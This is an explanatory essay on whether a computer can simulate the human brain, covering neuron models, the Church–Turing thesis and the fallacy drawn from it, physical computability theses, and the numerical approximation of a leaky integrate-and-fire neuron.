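# Can a computer correctly simulate the human brain, and should models be judged by correctness or usefulness?

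## What is a simulation of a brain?

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some of what a brain does. Some models cover a single cell, others a patch of cortex, and a few cover nearly every neuron of a small animal such as a fruit fly. Whole brain emulation, the most ambitious form, models one particular brain closely enough to behave in essentially the same way. Nobody has done this for a human. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain, simulating about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the group had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) still gives a hopeful forecast of simulating a small animal's brain function within several years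 and emulating a human brain perhaps within a lifetime.

Asking whether such a model could be correct takes some vocabulary from two fields, neuroscience and the theory of computation.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three working parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body combines them, and a long thin axon carries away the resulting spike, or action potential. A spike is a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so the neuron conveys information through their number and timing, not their shape.

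A synapse is the junction where the axon of one neuron meets another neuron. At most synapses in vertebrate brains, a tiny gap separates the two cells. When a spike arrives, the sending cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. The neurotransmitters open channels in the receiving cell's membrane, and charged atoms flow through, shifting the cell's voltage up or down. Each shift is around one millivolt, but the cell fires only when its voltage rises 20 to 30 millivolts above its resting level, so about 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short window to make it fire. A neuron in the cortex often connects to more than ten thousand others.

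The human brain is usually said to have about 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections, as in Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* The neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains, which support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count he found, from five elderly women, averaged 67 billion. This uncertainty of tens of billions of neurons matters little to the debate over simulation.

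A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *The Human Connectome* (Sporns, Tononi and Kötter, 2005) proposed the term for a map of the human brain. Complete synapse-level maps exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. A connectome records which cells connect to which, but it does not show how the circuit behaves. Running it as a program also requires rules for how each cell responds to its input.

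### How much detail a model can keep

Those rules can be simple or detailed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options, and the computing power they require rises steeply from one to the next.

Firing-rate models are among the least detailed simulations. They represent each neuron, or a whole population of neurons, with one number, the average rate of spiking, and leave out the timing of individual spikes.

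A point-neuron model keeps the spikes but gives the cell no shape, as if all its inputs landed on a single spot. The commonest version is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage u follows one equation:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here I(t) is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage u leaks back to its resting value u_rest. When u reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage, rather like a leaky bucket that tips over when full. Simulating one such neuron can take only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time, so the model is often used for large networks, but it leaves out some real behaviour, such as firing in bursts.

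A neuron's shape matters because a signal that arrives at the tip of a dendrite can act differently from one that arrives beside the cell body. Compartment models account for this by dividing the cell into segments, each with its own voltage, and simulating the current between neighbouring segments. Some use thousands of segments, although two to five may be enough in many situations.

Modellers can also represent the ion channels, the gates in the membrane that let charged atoms through. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived the classic equations in 1952 from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. In a Hodgkin–Huxley model, spikes arise from the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels, whereas in a point-neuron model the programmer writes in a rule that triggers them. A Hodgkin–Huxley model takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per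 millisecond, and more if every compartment has its own channels.

Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms. These simulations typically cover a few billionths of a second or less, or a few millionths on high-performance hardware, but many ion channels take thousandths of a second or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is unrealistic at present to simulate even one whole neuron this way for a useful length of time.

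The level of detail a brain model needs depends on scale separation, according to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a system with scale separation, small-scale events affect large-scale behaviour only through their combined effect, so a model can ignore the individual events. For example, the exact currents in a computer chip do not matter as long as each represents a 0 or a 1. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, because small eddies affect large ones. If the brain has a cut-off at some level above atoms, a model can leave out the details below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no cut-off.

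Nobody knows how much biological detail a brain simulation needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the whole brain emulation roadmap, participants put the required level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemical concentrations inside cells, though a couple suspected that protein structures would matter too. There is a little evidence that less detail may be enough. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them in full biophysical detail. The modellers also built a version using only point neurons, and its results were consistent with the detailed model's. That is encouraging, but it compares one model with another, for one small region, and a longer or more varied test might reveal differences between them.

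### What computers can and cannot do

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow without insight, like the steps of long division. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this idea precise with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that has an endless paper tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. Given enough time, it can compute anything a supercomputer can. A result is computable if some Turing machine produces it. For a number with endless decimals, such as π, the machine must produce as many digits as anyone asks for.

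The mathematician David Hilbert believed that every mathematical problem was solvable in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, Kurt Gödel, Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that he was wrong. People arguing about brains often use three terms for what computers cannot do as if they meant the same thing.

Something is uncomputable if no Turing machine can produce it, however long it runs. For example, every program length has a time limit after which any program of that length that is still running will run forever, but no algorithm can work out the limit for every length.

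A class of yes/no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. An engineer can often do this for one program, but, as the course notes *Hard Problems* explain, no algorithm can do it for every program.

A problem is intractable if an algorithm can solve it but needs more time or memory than any real machine could have. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with a jigsaw. A hundred pieces can go into a hundred places in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, so a machine that had to try them all would never finish, even though a completed puzzle is easy to check at a glance.

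A large network of simple neurons does not meet that standard just because it takes a lot of computing power. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about ten billion billion operations a second and one to three million gigabytes of memory.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that mimics the outward results of a system, and "emulation" for one that mimics its internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description". They took the word "emulation" from computer science. For example, a programmer who wants to play a 1980s console game on a modern laptop can simulate it by writing a new game that looks and feels the same, or can write an emulator, a program that imitates the console's processor and memory, and run the original game on it. Zanichelli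 and colleagues keep the distinction. For them, a simulation need not reproduce the causes inside its target, while an emulation reproduces the internal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

A language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on a person's diary would be a simulation in this sense. It might write new entries that the diarist's friends would think were genuine, but nothing inside it corresponds to the diarist's neurons, and it produces sentences in a different way than the diarist did. Schons, who led the report, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles.

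Even specialists use "simulation" inconsistently. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons calls language models highly successful "brain simulation models", but in his essay with the aeroplane he denies that they are brain simulators. Many scientists also use "simulation" for running any model on a computer, including emulations.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version in a footnote. Let a system have a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, given some input I, and let its output O depend on the state through a function g:

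x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the system if, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same output within some tolerance. It also emulates the system if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two calculators might both answer 42 to 6 × 7, one by looking it up in a table and the other by adding 7 six times. Their rules differ, so neither emulates the other. A calculator that adds 7 six times in binary, however, would emulate one that does so in decimal.

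Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level, and experts choose different ones. The console emulator tracks bits and ignores electrons. Similarly, a network of point neurons with a fly's true wiring may emulate the fly at the level of spikes while leaving out ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a minimal brain emulation if it includes roughly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, at least point neurons, and time steps fine enough for spikes. Schons, in his guide, reserves "biologically faithful" emulation for models that add compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. Even the definition of "whole brain" varies. The full report sets it at 90 per cent of the neurons, and its web summary at 95 per cent. These definitions are conventions, and reasonable people could choose others.

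The report also grades behaviour separately from biology. Its behaviour scales cover how complex a model's actions are, how much personality it shows, how it handles unfamiliar situations and over what time span it learns. The diary model could score fairly well on some of these and still score nothing for biology.

### Four obstacles

Four different things could stop a computer from simulating a brain correctly, and arguments on the subject tend to slide from one to another.

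The most basic obstacle to simulating a brain is that there may be no algorithm for what it does. Sandberg and Bostrom list among their assumptions that brain activity is computable or, failing that, that its uncomputable aspects have no relevant effect on behaviour. An uncomputable process would therefore rule out a simulation only if it made a difference to what the person does. They list separately the assumption that a real computer could run the model in practice, because an algorithm may exist but be too slow to use.

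Even if an algorithm for simulating the brain exists and runs fast enough, its output can drift away from what the brain does. Weather forecasters have good equations for the atmosphere, but small errors in their estimate of today's weather grow until the forecast for a distant day is worthless. Brains may well behave this way, and they are also noisy.

Even if brains were perfectly computable and well behaved, a modeller would still need measurements to work out how strong each synapse is and how each cell responds. The worm shows that this problem is very different from a shortage of computing power. Schons notes that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times the worm's 300, yet no one has a convincing digital worm. He thinks modellers lack the data to set the parameters. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* reports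 on a review that makes a similar point about human models, that the data constraining a model matter more than its number of neurons.

The remaining obstacle is deciding what counts as correct. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success include "functional" emulation, which produces recognisable activity such as slow-wave sleep and waking; "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and learning; and "individual" emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than it resembles any other. A program could meet the functional standard and fail the individual one. It might satisfy someone studying how a drug alters sleep rhythms, but someone who hoped to have their memories copied would call it a failure.

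## Does the Church–Turing thesis show that a computer can simulate a brain?

If no algorithm does what a brain does, no computer can simulate one correctly, however fast it runs. The thesis that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936 doesn't rule out this possibility, because it is about what a person can calculate with pencil and paper. Many philosophers have mistakenly thought it shows that a computer can carry out any process that follows definite rules. The better argument that a computer could simulate a brain comes from physics, and it is less certain than a theorem.

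### What Church and Turing claimed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis concerns effective methods, which are algorithms that a person could in principle carry out with only pencil and paper. One example is testing a logical formula by working through every combination of true and false. Turing designed his imaginary machine as a model of a person doing this kind of work. In the 1930s, governments, businesses and research establishments employed thousands of people, called "computers", to do long calculations by rote.

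The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function whose values a person could find by an effective method. A function here is a rule that gives one output for each input, such as squaring a number.

Turing argued for this by analysing how a person calculates. The person can recognise only a finite number of symbols and can take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance. What the person does next depends on the symbols in view and on their state of mind, and only a finite number of states of mind need counting. Every step breaks down into operations that each change at most one symbol. Turing showed that a machine with a tape and a table of rules can match all of this. Church had arrived at the same set of functions by a different route, and so did other mathematicians. Because such different definitions agree, few logicians doubt the thesis.

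Turing's list does not fit a whole brain, though. He could assume a finite number of states of mind because a person doing a sum would make mistakes if they confused two nearly identical ones. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) that this is no reason to think people have only a finite number of states when they are not calculating. Neuroscientists normally describe a neuron with equations in which the voltage can take any value in a continuous range, so even one cell has infinitely many possible states.

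### The Church–Turing fallacy

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, the philosopher Jack Copeland called it the "Church–Turing fallacy" to believe that the thesis, or some theorem that Turing or Church proved, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. He found this fallacy on both sides of the debate about whether computers can think. John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, denied that running a program could be enough to produce a mind, but he thought it obvious that a computer could simulate a brain. He reasoned that, by "Church's thesis", a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps.

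A Turing machine may be unable to simulate a device that follows precise steps, because some of the steps might be impossible for a person with pencil and paper. Turing described such a device in his 1938 doctoral thesis. It is an ordinary Turing machine with an added "oracle", a part that solves a problem no Turing machine can solve, such as the halting problem. The device follows its instructions one at a time, but no ordinary Turing machine can simulate it. Turing left open how an oracle might work, and perhaps nobody could ever build one. Copeland's logical point is that a brain containing something like an oracle would not contradict anything Turing or Church proved.

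The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar mistake in 1990, when they wrote that Turing's results allow a standard computer with enough time and memory to produce any systematic pattern of responses. Answering 1 if a program will halt and 0 if it will not is a systematic pattern, but Turing's results imply that no standard computer can produce it for every program.

Piccinini thinks the earliest example may be a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of simplified neurons, which are as powerful as Turing machines if they also have a tape to write on. Von Neumann concluded in 1951 that a suitable finite network can produce anything that someone can put "completely and unambiguously" into words. If he meant behaviour that a person could work out by an effective method, he was right, but he had only assumed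 that the brain's behaviour is of this kind. If he meant any behaviour with an exact description, he was wrong, because the halting pattern also has an exact description.

The mistake is easy to make, even by accident. In a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini complained that an encyclopedia had printed it in his entry. He had written that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers can perform any computation, and that if mental processes are also computations, computers can reproduce them. Editing removed the condition that mental processes are computations, so in the published entry Turing's thesis alone implied that computers can reproduce the mind.

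Piccinini's original sentences were sound. If what a brain does is computation in the ordinary sense, then by the Church–Turing thesis some Turing machine can do the same computation. But the thesis gives no reason to believe that what a brain does is computation, and evidence for that has to come from studying brains.

### Three claims about physical systems

To say anything about brains as physical objects, we need a claim about physics. Physicists and philosophers have proposed several, and they often call them all "the physical Church–Turing thesis", which makes them sound better established than they are. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, separate three versions:

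- The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy that someone specifies.
- The super-bold thesis is that an algorithm can answer every question about the behaviour of any physical system.

They use "physical" to cover anything that the actual laws of nature allow, including machines that nobody has built.

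The super-bold thesis entails the bold one, and the bold thesis entails the modest one. If a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, it can simulate those that are computers. The reverse does not follow, because every possible computer might be limited to what Turing machines can compute while some other system, such as a turbulent river, behaves in a way that no Turing machine could simulate.

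The bold thesis does not entail the super-bold one either, because some questions about a system concern its entire future. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gave the example of whether the solar system is stable. A computer might be able to calculate the planets' positions on any date, to any desired accuracy, even if no algorithm can determine whether they will stay together forever. Similarly, one computer can simulate another for any number of steps, but the halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

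The bold thesis bears most directly on brain simulation. The modest thesis implies only that *if* the brain is a computer, it is not a hypercomputer, a device that produces results no Turing machine can. As Piccinini says, it leaves open whether the brain, the weather or the solar system is a computer at all. The super-bold thesis is stronger than a modeller needs, because simulating a day of brain activity requires knowing the brain's state at each moment of that day, not the answer to every question about its unlimited future.

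Some versions of the bold thesis are false. Piccinini takes it to mean that physical systems generate only functions that Turing machines can compute. But physicists describe quantities such as voltage with real numbers, which can have endless decimals, and there are far more real numbers than possible inputs to a Turing machine. A machine therefore cannot even write down most voltages exactly, so it cannot compute exactly what happens to them. Copeland and Shagrir accept this but think it shows little of interest. Their version requires only an approximation as close as anyone likes. For example, a machine can add two voltages correctly to ten decimal places if it is given each voltage to a few more places than that. Mathematicians have an exact definition of the functions that a machine can approximate in this way, and addition is one of them.

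### The argument from physics

With the bold thesis, the argument that a computer could simulate a brain is short:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. The laws of physics are computable, so a Turing machine can work out what any finite physical system will do, to any accuracy asked for.
3. Therefore a Turing machine can simulate the brain to any accuracy asked for.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Few scientists would dispute the premise that the brain is a finite physical system, although someone who thinks that a non-physical soul acts on the brain would reject it. The brain contains a limited number of atoms. It constantly receives signals from the rest of the body, but a simulation could take these as inputs or simulate the body too.

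The premise about physical laws is more open to question. It is an empirical claim that experiments could in principle disprove. In 1985 the physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch independently proposed something like it. Wolfram held that universal computers can simulate any physical system. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) explicitly presented Deutsch's version as a principle of physics, which he thought was implicit in the work of Church and Turing.

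The best support for the claim that physical processes are computable is the record of physics so far. Copeland and Shagrir note that the known laws of physics, by and large, produce computable functions. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, writes that physicists generally assume a Turing machine could calculate the future value of anything they can measure. According to him, nobody has proposed an experiment in which we would know a closed system's complete starting state but could not, even in theory, compute a later measurement. This is good evidence that the physics in a brain is computable, since a brain consists of ordinary matter at ordinary temperatures.

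There is also a partial proof, by the logician Robin Gandy. In 1980 he showed that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that meets four conditions. Roughly, the device's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and come in a limited number of types, signals cannot travel faster than some maximum speed, and each part responds only to its surroundings. It is reasonable to assume that a brain meets these conditions, but Gandy's proof covers only devices that move between separate states without randomness, like a digital computer. Neurons, at least as neuroscientists usually describe them, vary continuously and are noisy.

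The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that noise makes a physical system easier to simulate. Random fluctuations blur very small differences, so nothing the system does can reliably depend on the twentieth decimal place of a voltage. A Turing machine that tracks the system slightly more precisely than the noise allows will therefore do as well as the system itself. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, replies that this assumes a fixed limit to precision. If the noise could keep falling, each new level of precision might need a new program, and there might be no algorithm for finding the next one.

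Copeland's reply shows that Chalmers's argument is not a proof, but I doubt that the gap matters for brains. A human brain lives for a century or so at most, at about 37 °C, and at that temperature its molecules never stop jostling.

If noise leaves a brain with only a finite number of states that make a difference, an algorithm for it is almost guaranteed to exist. Copeland accepts that a Turing machine can perfectly simulate any system with a limited number of separate states by looking up its behaviour in a finite table. But a table that listed only which of 86 billion neurons were firing would need a row for every combination, and the number of combinations is about 26 billion digits long. There might also be no way to fill in the table except by watching the system itself. Modellers want a program that works out the brain's behaviour from a manageable set of laws and measurements, which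 is a stronger requirement than the existence of an algorithm in the strict sense.

### Why the theses remain open

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three theses is true. They have doubts about the bold thesis partly because a familiar law of physics is an exception to the pattern of computable laws. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the ordinary wave equation can start in a computable state and evolve into an uncomputable one. Pitowsky thought this did not refute the bold thesis, because the starting state is so complicated that we would hardly expect it in nature, and because physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

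Randomness raises another doubt. Church proved in 1940 that no Turing machine can produce an infinite random sequence. If the universe contains real randomness, and some system could produce random digits without limit, the bold thesis is false. A brain is not such a system, because it lives for a finite time and only a finite number of chance events happen in it. A computer could store any finite list of these events, but it could not predict them. Piccinini concludes that a computer model of an unpredictable system can only indicate the paths the system might take.

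The main challenge to the modest thesis is more exotic. Pitowsky and the mathematician István Németi each proposed a hypercomputer that would exploit Einstein's theory of relativity. To find out whether a program ever halts, one computer writes down "never halts" and sends the program to a second computer, which runs it. The two are placed where time passes so differently for them, for instance around a huge rotating black hole, that the second can run the program forever while only an hour passes for the first. If the program halts, the second computer sends a signal and the first changes its answer. After an hour, the first computer's answer is correct.

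Physicists have found serious problems with this. The signal might arrive with enough energy to destroy the machine receiving it, and a program that runs forever may need unlimited memory. Németi and his colleagues have proposed solutions and think people might build such a machine one day. Philosophers also disagree about whether it would count as *computing* the answer, because an ordinary algorithm has no step that comes after infinitely many other steps. Even if such a machine could compute the answer, Piccinini sees little reason to believe that a small organ like the brain has access to exotic regions of space and time.

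The super-bold thesis faces the most serious challenge, because researchers have found questions about idealised quantum materials that no algorithm can answer in every case. It is still unclear whether any real material is like the idealised ones.

The theses are open, but the known challenges to them involve black holes, endless random sequences and contrived waves, none of which has much bearing on brains. A serious objection to the argument from physics would have to identify something uncomputable that brains do. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks mathematical insight is an example, but his claim is very controversial. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* leaves open whether a completed neuroscience will need uncomputable functions.

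Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a suitable program exists, not how to find it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can write adequate equations for a system as complex as the brain. The argument also doesn't show that the brain is a computer. The bold thesis applies to stomachs and hurricanes as much as to brains, so Piccinini calls it a "Pyrrhic victory" for anyone hoping to explain the mind as computation. He thinks the claim that the brain computes, in a sense that explains thinking, needs separate evidence.

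### Would a quantum computer make a difference?

Deutsch's own principle was stronger than the bold thesis. He proposed that a universal computer operating by finite means can simulate every finite physical system *perfectly*. He saw that this is false if the computer is a Turing machine and the system obeys classical physics, because a classical system has a continuous range of states and a Turing machine has only discrete ones.

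There are two ways to fix this. Copeland and Shagrir keep the Turing machine but replace "perfectly" with "to any specified accuracy". Deutsch instead replaced the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer, a general-purpose computer whose parts obey quantum physics, and said that it could perfectly simulate every finite system that could really exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not prove this.

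As Copeland notes in his paper on the broad conception of computation, the quantum version of a Turing machine computes only functions that an ordinary Turing machine can compute, so quantum computing gives no reason to think that a brain using quantum effects could compute more. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one by keeping a list of numbers that describes its state. The list doubles in length with every added qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Fifty qubits need about a million billion numbers, and 300 need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. With unlimited time and memory, the simulation would still be possible.

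Quantum computers therefore affect how efficiently a computer could simulate a brain. Many computer scientists have assumed the "extended" Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary Turing machine is roughly as efficient as any other computer. More precisely, if some device solves a problem in T steps, a Turing machine needs at most T^k steps for some fixed number k. Whether quantum computers refute this thesis is debated. Even if thinking depended on large, delicate quantum states in the brain, the simulation would still be computable, but an ordinary computer might be impractically slow at it and a quantum computer might not.

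However, quantum theory does not settle whether everything in nature is computable. Its basic rules require only that a system change reversibly and that the probabilities keep adding up to one. The physicist Michael Nielsen has pointed out that these rules allow, in theory, a process that flips a bit exactly when a given program would halt. Deutsch's quantum computer could not carry out this process for every program. Whether any natural process could do so is an empirical question, as is the bold thesis.

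## How does a computer approximate a continuous physical process?

A neuron's voltage changes smoothly, but a digital computer works in separate steps on numbers with a limited number of digits. Under the bold thesis, a simulation is still good enough if the modeller can make its error as small as anyone asks. This is routine for most equations in neuroscience, and one model neuron is enough to show how it works. It is harder for a voltage that exactly touches the spike threshold and for Pour-El and Richards's uncomputable wave.

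### One neuron, step by step

Recall that the voltage u of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron follows the equation

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Suppose the time constant τ is 20 ms, the resting voltage is −70 mV, and a steady current provides an input R · I of 20 mV. The neuron starts at rest and, for now, has no threshold. Its voltage rises quickly at first, then more slowly towards −50 mV, where the leak cancels the input.

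This equation is simple enough to have an exact solution, which the textbook section Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives:

u(t) = u_rest + R · I · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

After 10 ms the voltage is −70 + 20 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or about −62.13 mV.

Most models of neurons have no such formula, so a computer has to approximate the voltage in steps. The simplest way, Euler's method, holds the rate of change constant during each short step. At the start there is no leak, so the voltage rises at 20/20 = 1 mV per millisecond, and after one millisecond the computer puts it at −69 mV. The leak is now 1 mV, so the rate falls to 19/20 = 0.95 mV per millisecond, and the next value is −68.05 mV. After ten steps the computer reaches −61.97 mV, which is about 0.156 mV too high because the true rate falls during each step, while the method keeps using the rate from the beginning of the step.

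Smaller steps reduce the error:

| Step | Number of steps | Voltage after 10 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | −61.975 mV | 0.156 mV |
| 0.1 ms | 100 | −62.115 mV | 0.015 mV |
| 0.01 ms | 1,000 | −62.129 mV | 0.0015 mV |

### What accuracy costs

With Euler's method, reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many steps. Simulating these 10 ms with an error of a millionth of a millivolt would take about 1.5 million steps. A computer can easily do that for one neuron, but doing it for the brain's 86 billion neurons would take a lot of computation.

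Other methods need less computation. Heun's method calculates the rate at the start of a step, uses it to estimate where the step will end, calculates the rate there too, and moves at the average of the two. With steps of 1 ms, it calculates twenty rates for this neuron, and its error is about 0.0026 mV, nearly six times smaller than the error from Euler's method with a hundred rates.

For this equation, a computer can avoid the stepping error altogether. Every millisecond, the gap between the voltage and its final value of −50 mV shrinks to e^(−1/20), or about 0.95123, of its previous size. Euler's method in effect multiplies the gap by 0.95 instead, which causes its entire error. NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, uses the exact factor, as its documentation explains in *Integrating neural models using exact integration*. This method works because the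 equation is linear, and it works only for certain shapes of input. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are not linear, so modellers who use them have to take small steps.

Even the exact method involves some rounding, because a computer normally stores only about 16 digits of a number like 0.95123…. Rounding errors can build up over many steps, but a modeller can reduce them by storing more digits, and a Turing machine has unlimited tape for storing digits.

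Some equations take a lot of computation to solve by any method. According to *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (Bacho, Selivanova and Ziegler, 2026), solving ordinary differential equations to more and more digits can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but that may take an enormous amount of time. That is the worst case, and the equation for a leaky neuron is among the easiest to solve.

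An error of 0.156 mV is about a sixth of the shift that one arriving spike typically causes. It is also smaller than the error from a slightly wrong time constant. If τ were really 19 ms, the voltage after 10 ms would be about 0.3 mV higher than if it were 20 ms, and extra steps would not correct a model that used 20 ms.

In this neuron, errors also shrink with time. If the simulated voltage starts 1 mV too high, it will be only about 0.6 mV too high after 10 ms. In a chaotic system, small errors instead grow exponentially.

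### Computable numbers and computable functions

Logicians have defined precisely what "as accurate as anyone asks" means. Copeland and Shagrir use definitions that the Polish mathematician Andrzej Grzegorczyk published in the 1950s.

A real number r is computable if a Turing machine can produce a sequence of fractions x₁, x₂, x₃, … that approaches r at a known rate. There must be a computable function d such that

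|r − xₙ| < 1/2^m whenever n ≥ d(m)

The function d gives how far along the sequence the modeller must go to reach a given accuracy. The modeller needs d because a sequence can approach a number without anyone being able to work out how close it has got.

The exact voltage after 10 ms is a computable number, even though its digits never end. It equals −50 − 20 × e^(−0.5), and e^(−0.5) is the sum of the infinite series 1 − 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.0208 + 0.0026 − …. Stopping the sum at any term leaves an error smaller than the next term. The first five terms add up to 0.6068, the next term is about 0.0003, and the true value is 0.6065.

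A function f, which turns one real number into another, is computable if it meets two conditions:

- **Sequential computability.** If r₁, r₂, r₃, … is a computable sequence of real numbers, then f(r₁), f(r₂), f(r₃), … is one too. A single program has to produce the whole sequence.
- **Effective uniform continuity.** On any closed interval with computable ends, there is a computable function g such that |f(r) − f(r′)| < 1/2^k whenever |r − r′| < 1/g(k). In other words, a program can work out how precisely it needs to know the input to get the output to a given accuracy.

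The model neuron meets both. If it starts at voltage u₀, its voltage after 10 ms is −50 + (u₀ + 50) × e^(−0.5). If two starting voltages differ by 0.01 mV, the voltages after 10 ms differ by about 0.006 mV, so the starting voltage can be slightly less accurate than the final voltage needs to be.

Piccinini argued that turning one voltage into another must be an uncomputable operation, since a machine cannot write down most voltages exactly. It need not be uncomputable by these definitions because, as Copeland and Shagrir reply, a computable function can have uncomputable inputs and outputs. Let H be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program eventually halts and 0 if it never does. No Turing machine can print all the digits of H, because that would solve the halting problem. Now suppose the neuron starts at −70 + H millivolts. Someone who measures this voltage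 to within 0.001 mV can calculate the voltage 10 ms later to within about 0.0006 mV, and a better measurement gives a better answer. The digits of H come from the measurement, so the computer never has to produce them, and an uncomputable voltage is no harder to simulate than any other voltage that nobody knows exactly.

### When the voltage just touches the threshold

Grzegorczyk's second condition rules out sudden jumps, such as a spike. If the model neuron's threshold is −50 mV, an input of 20 mV brings its voltage closer and closer to the threshold, but the neuron never fires. With 20.001 mV it fires after about 198 ms, and with 20.000001 mV after about 336 ms. If a modeller knows only that the input is 20.000 mV to three decimal places, they cannot tell whether the neuron will fire.

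Using more decimal places does not always let a computer determine whether the neuron fires. Bacho and colleagues point out that any computation that finishes has read only finitely many digits of its input, so its result must depend continuously on that input. But the neuron's response jumps from not firing to firing at a single input value.

Having a program that generates every digit of the voltage doesn't solve the problem either, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether two computable numbers are equal. Any program P defines a binary number x that has a 0 after the point for every step on which P is still running, then a 1 followed by only 0s if P halts. This x is computable, since finding its first fifty digits takes at most fifty steps of P. It equals 0 exactly when P never halts, but if P does halt, the 1 may not appear until the billionth digit. An algorithm that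 could always tell whether x equals 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Now suppose that a brief pulse of current raises the voltage to a peak of −50 − x millivolts and then ends. The neuron fires only if x is 0, because only then does the voltage reach the threshold. If the peak is below the threshold, calculating enough digits will show this. But if the peak exactly touches the threshold, the computer will keep producing −50.000…, and the modeller can never tell whether a later digit will differ. A wrong guess could put the simulated voltage off by perhaps 20 mV, because a spike resets the voltage. If the model is taken literally, then, no single program can correctly simulate even this very simple neuron for every possible input.

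This comes largely from the model, because a sharp threshold is a simplification. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, ion channels open gradually to produce a spike. Near the threshold, a tiny change in input can make a large difference to the voltage a few milliseconds later, but the voltage still varies continuously with the input. A modeller can therefore always compute that voltage to a chosen accuracy by using enough digits.

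Noise makes exact ties matter even less. If random fluctuations shift the peak by around 1 mV each time, the chance that it exactly touches the threshold is zero. The same pulse also no longer always produces the same response, so a modeller would want to know the probability that the neuron fires. If the average peak is at the threshold, the neuron will fire on about half of the trials. This probability changes smoothly with the average peak, so a program can calculate it. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mV, an error of 0.001 mV in the average peak changes the probability by only about 0.04 percentage points.

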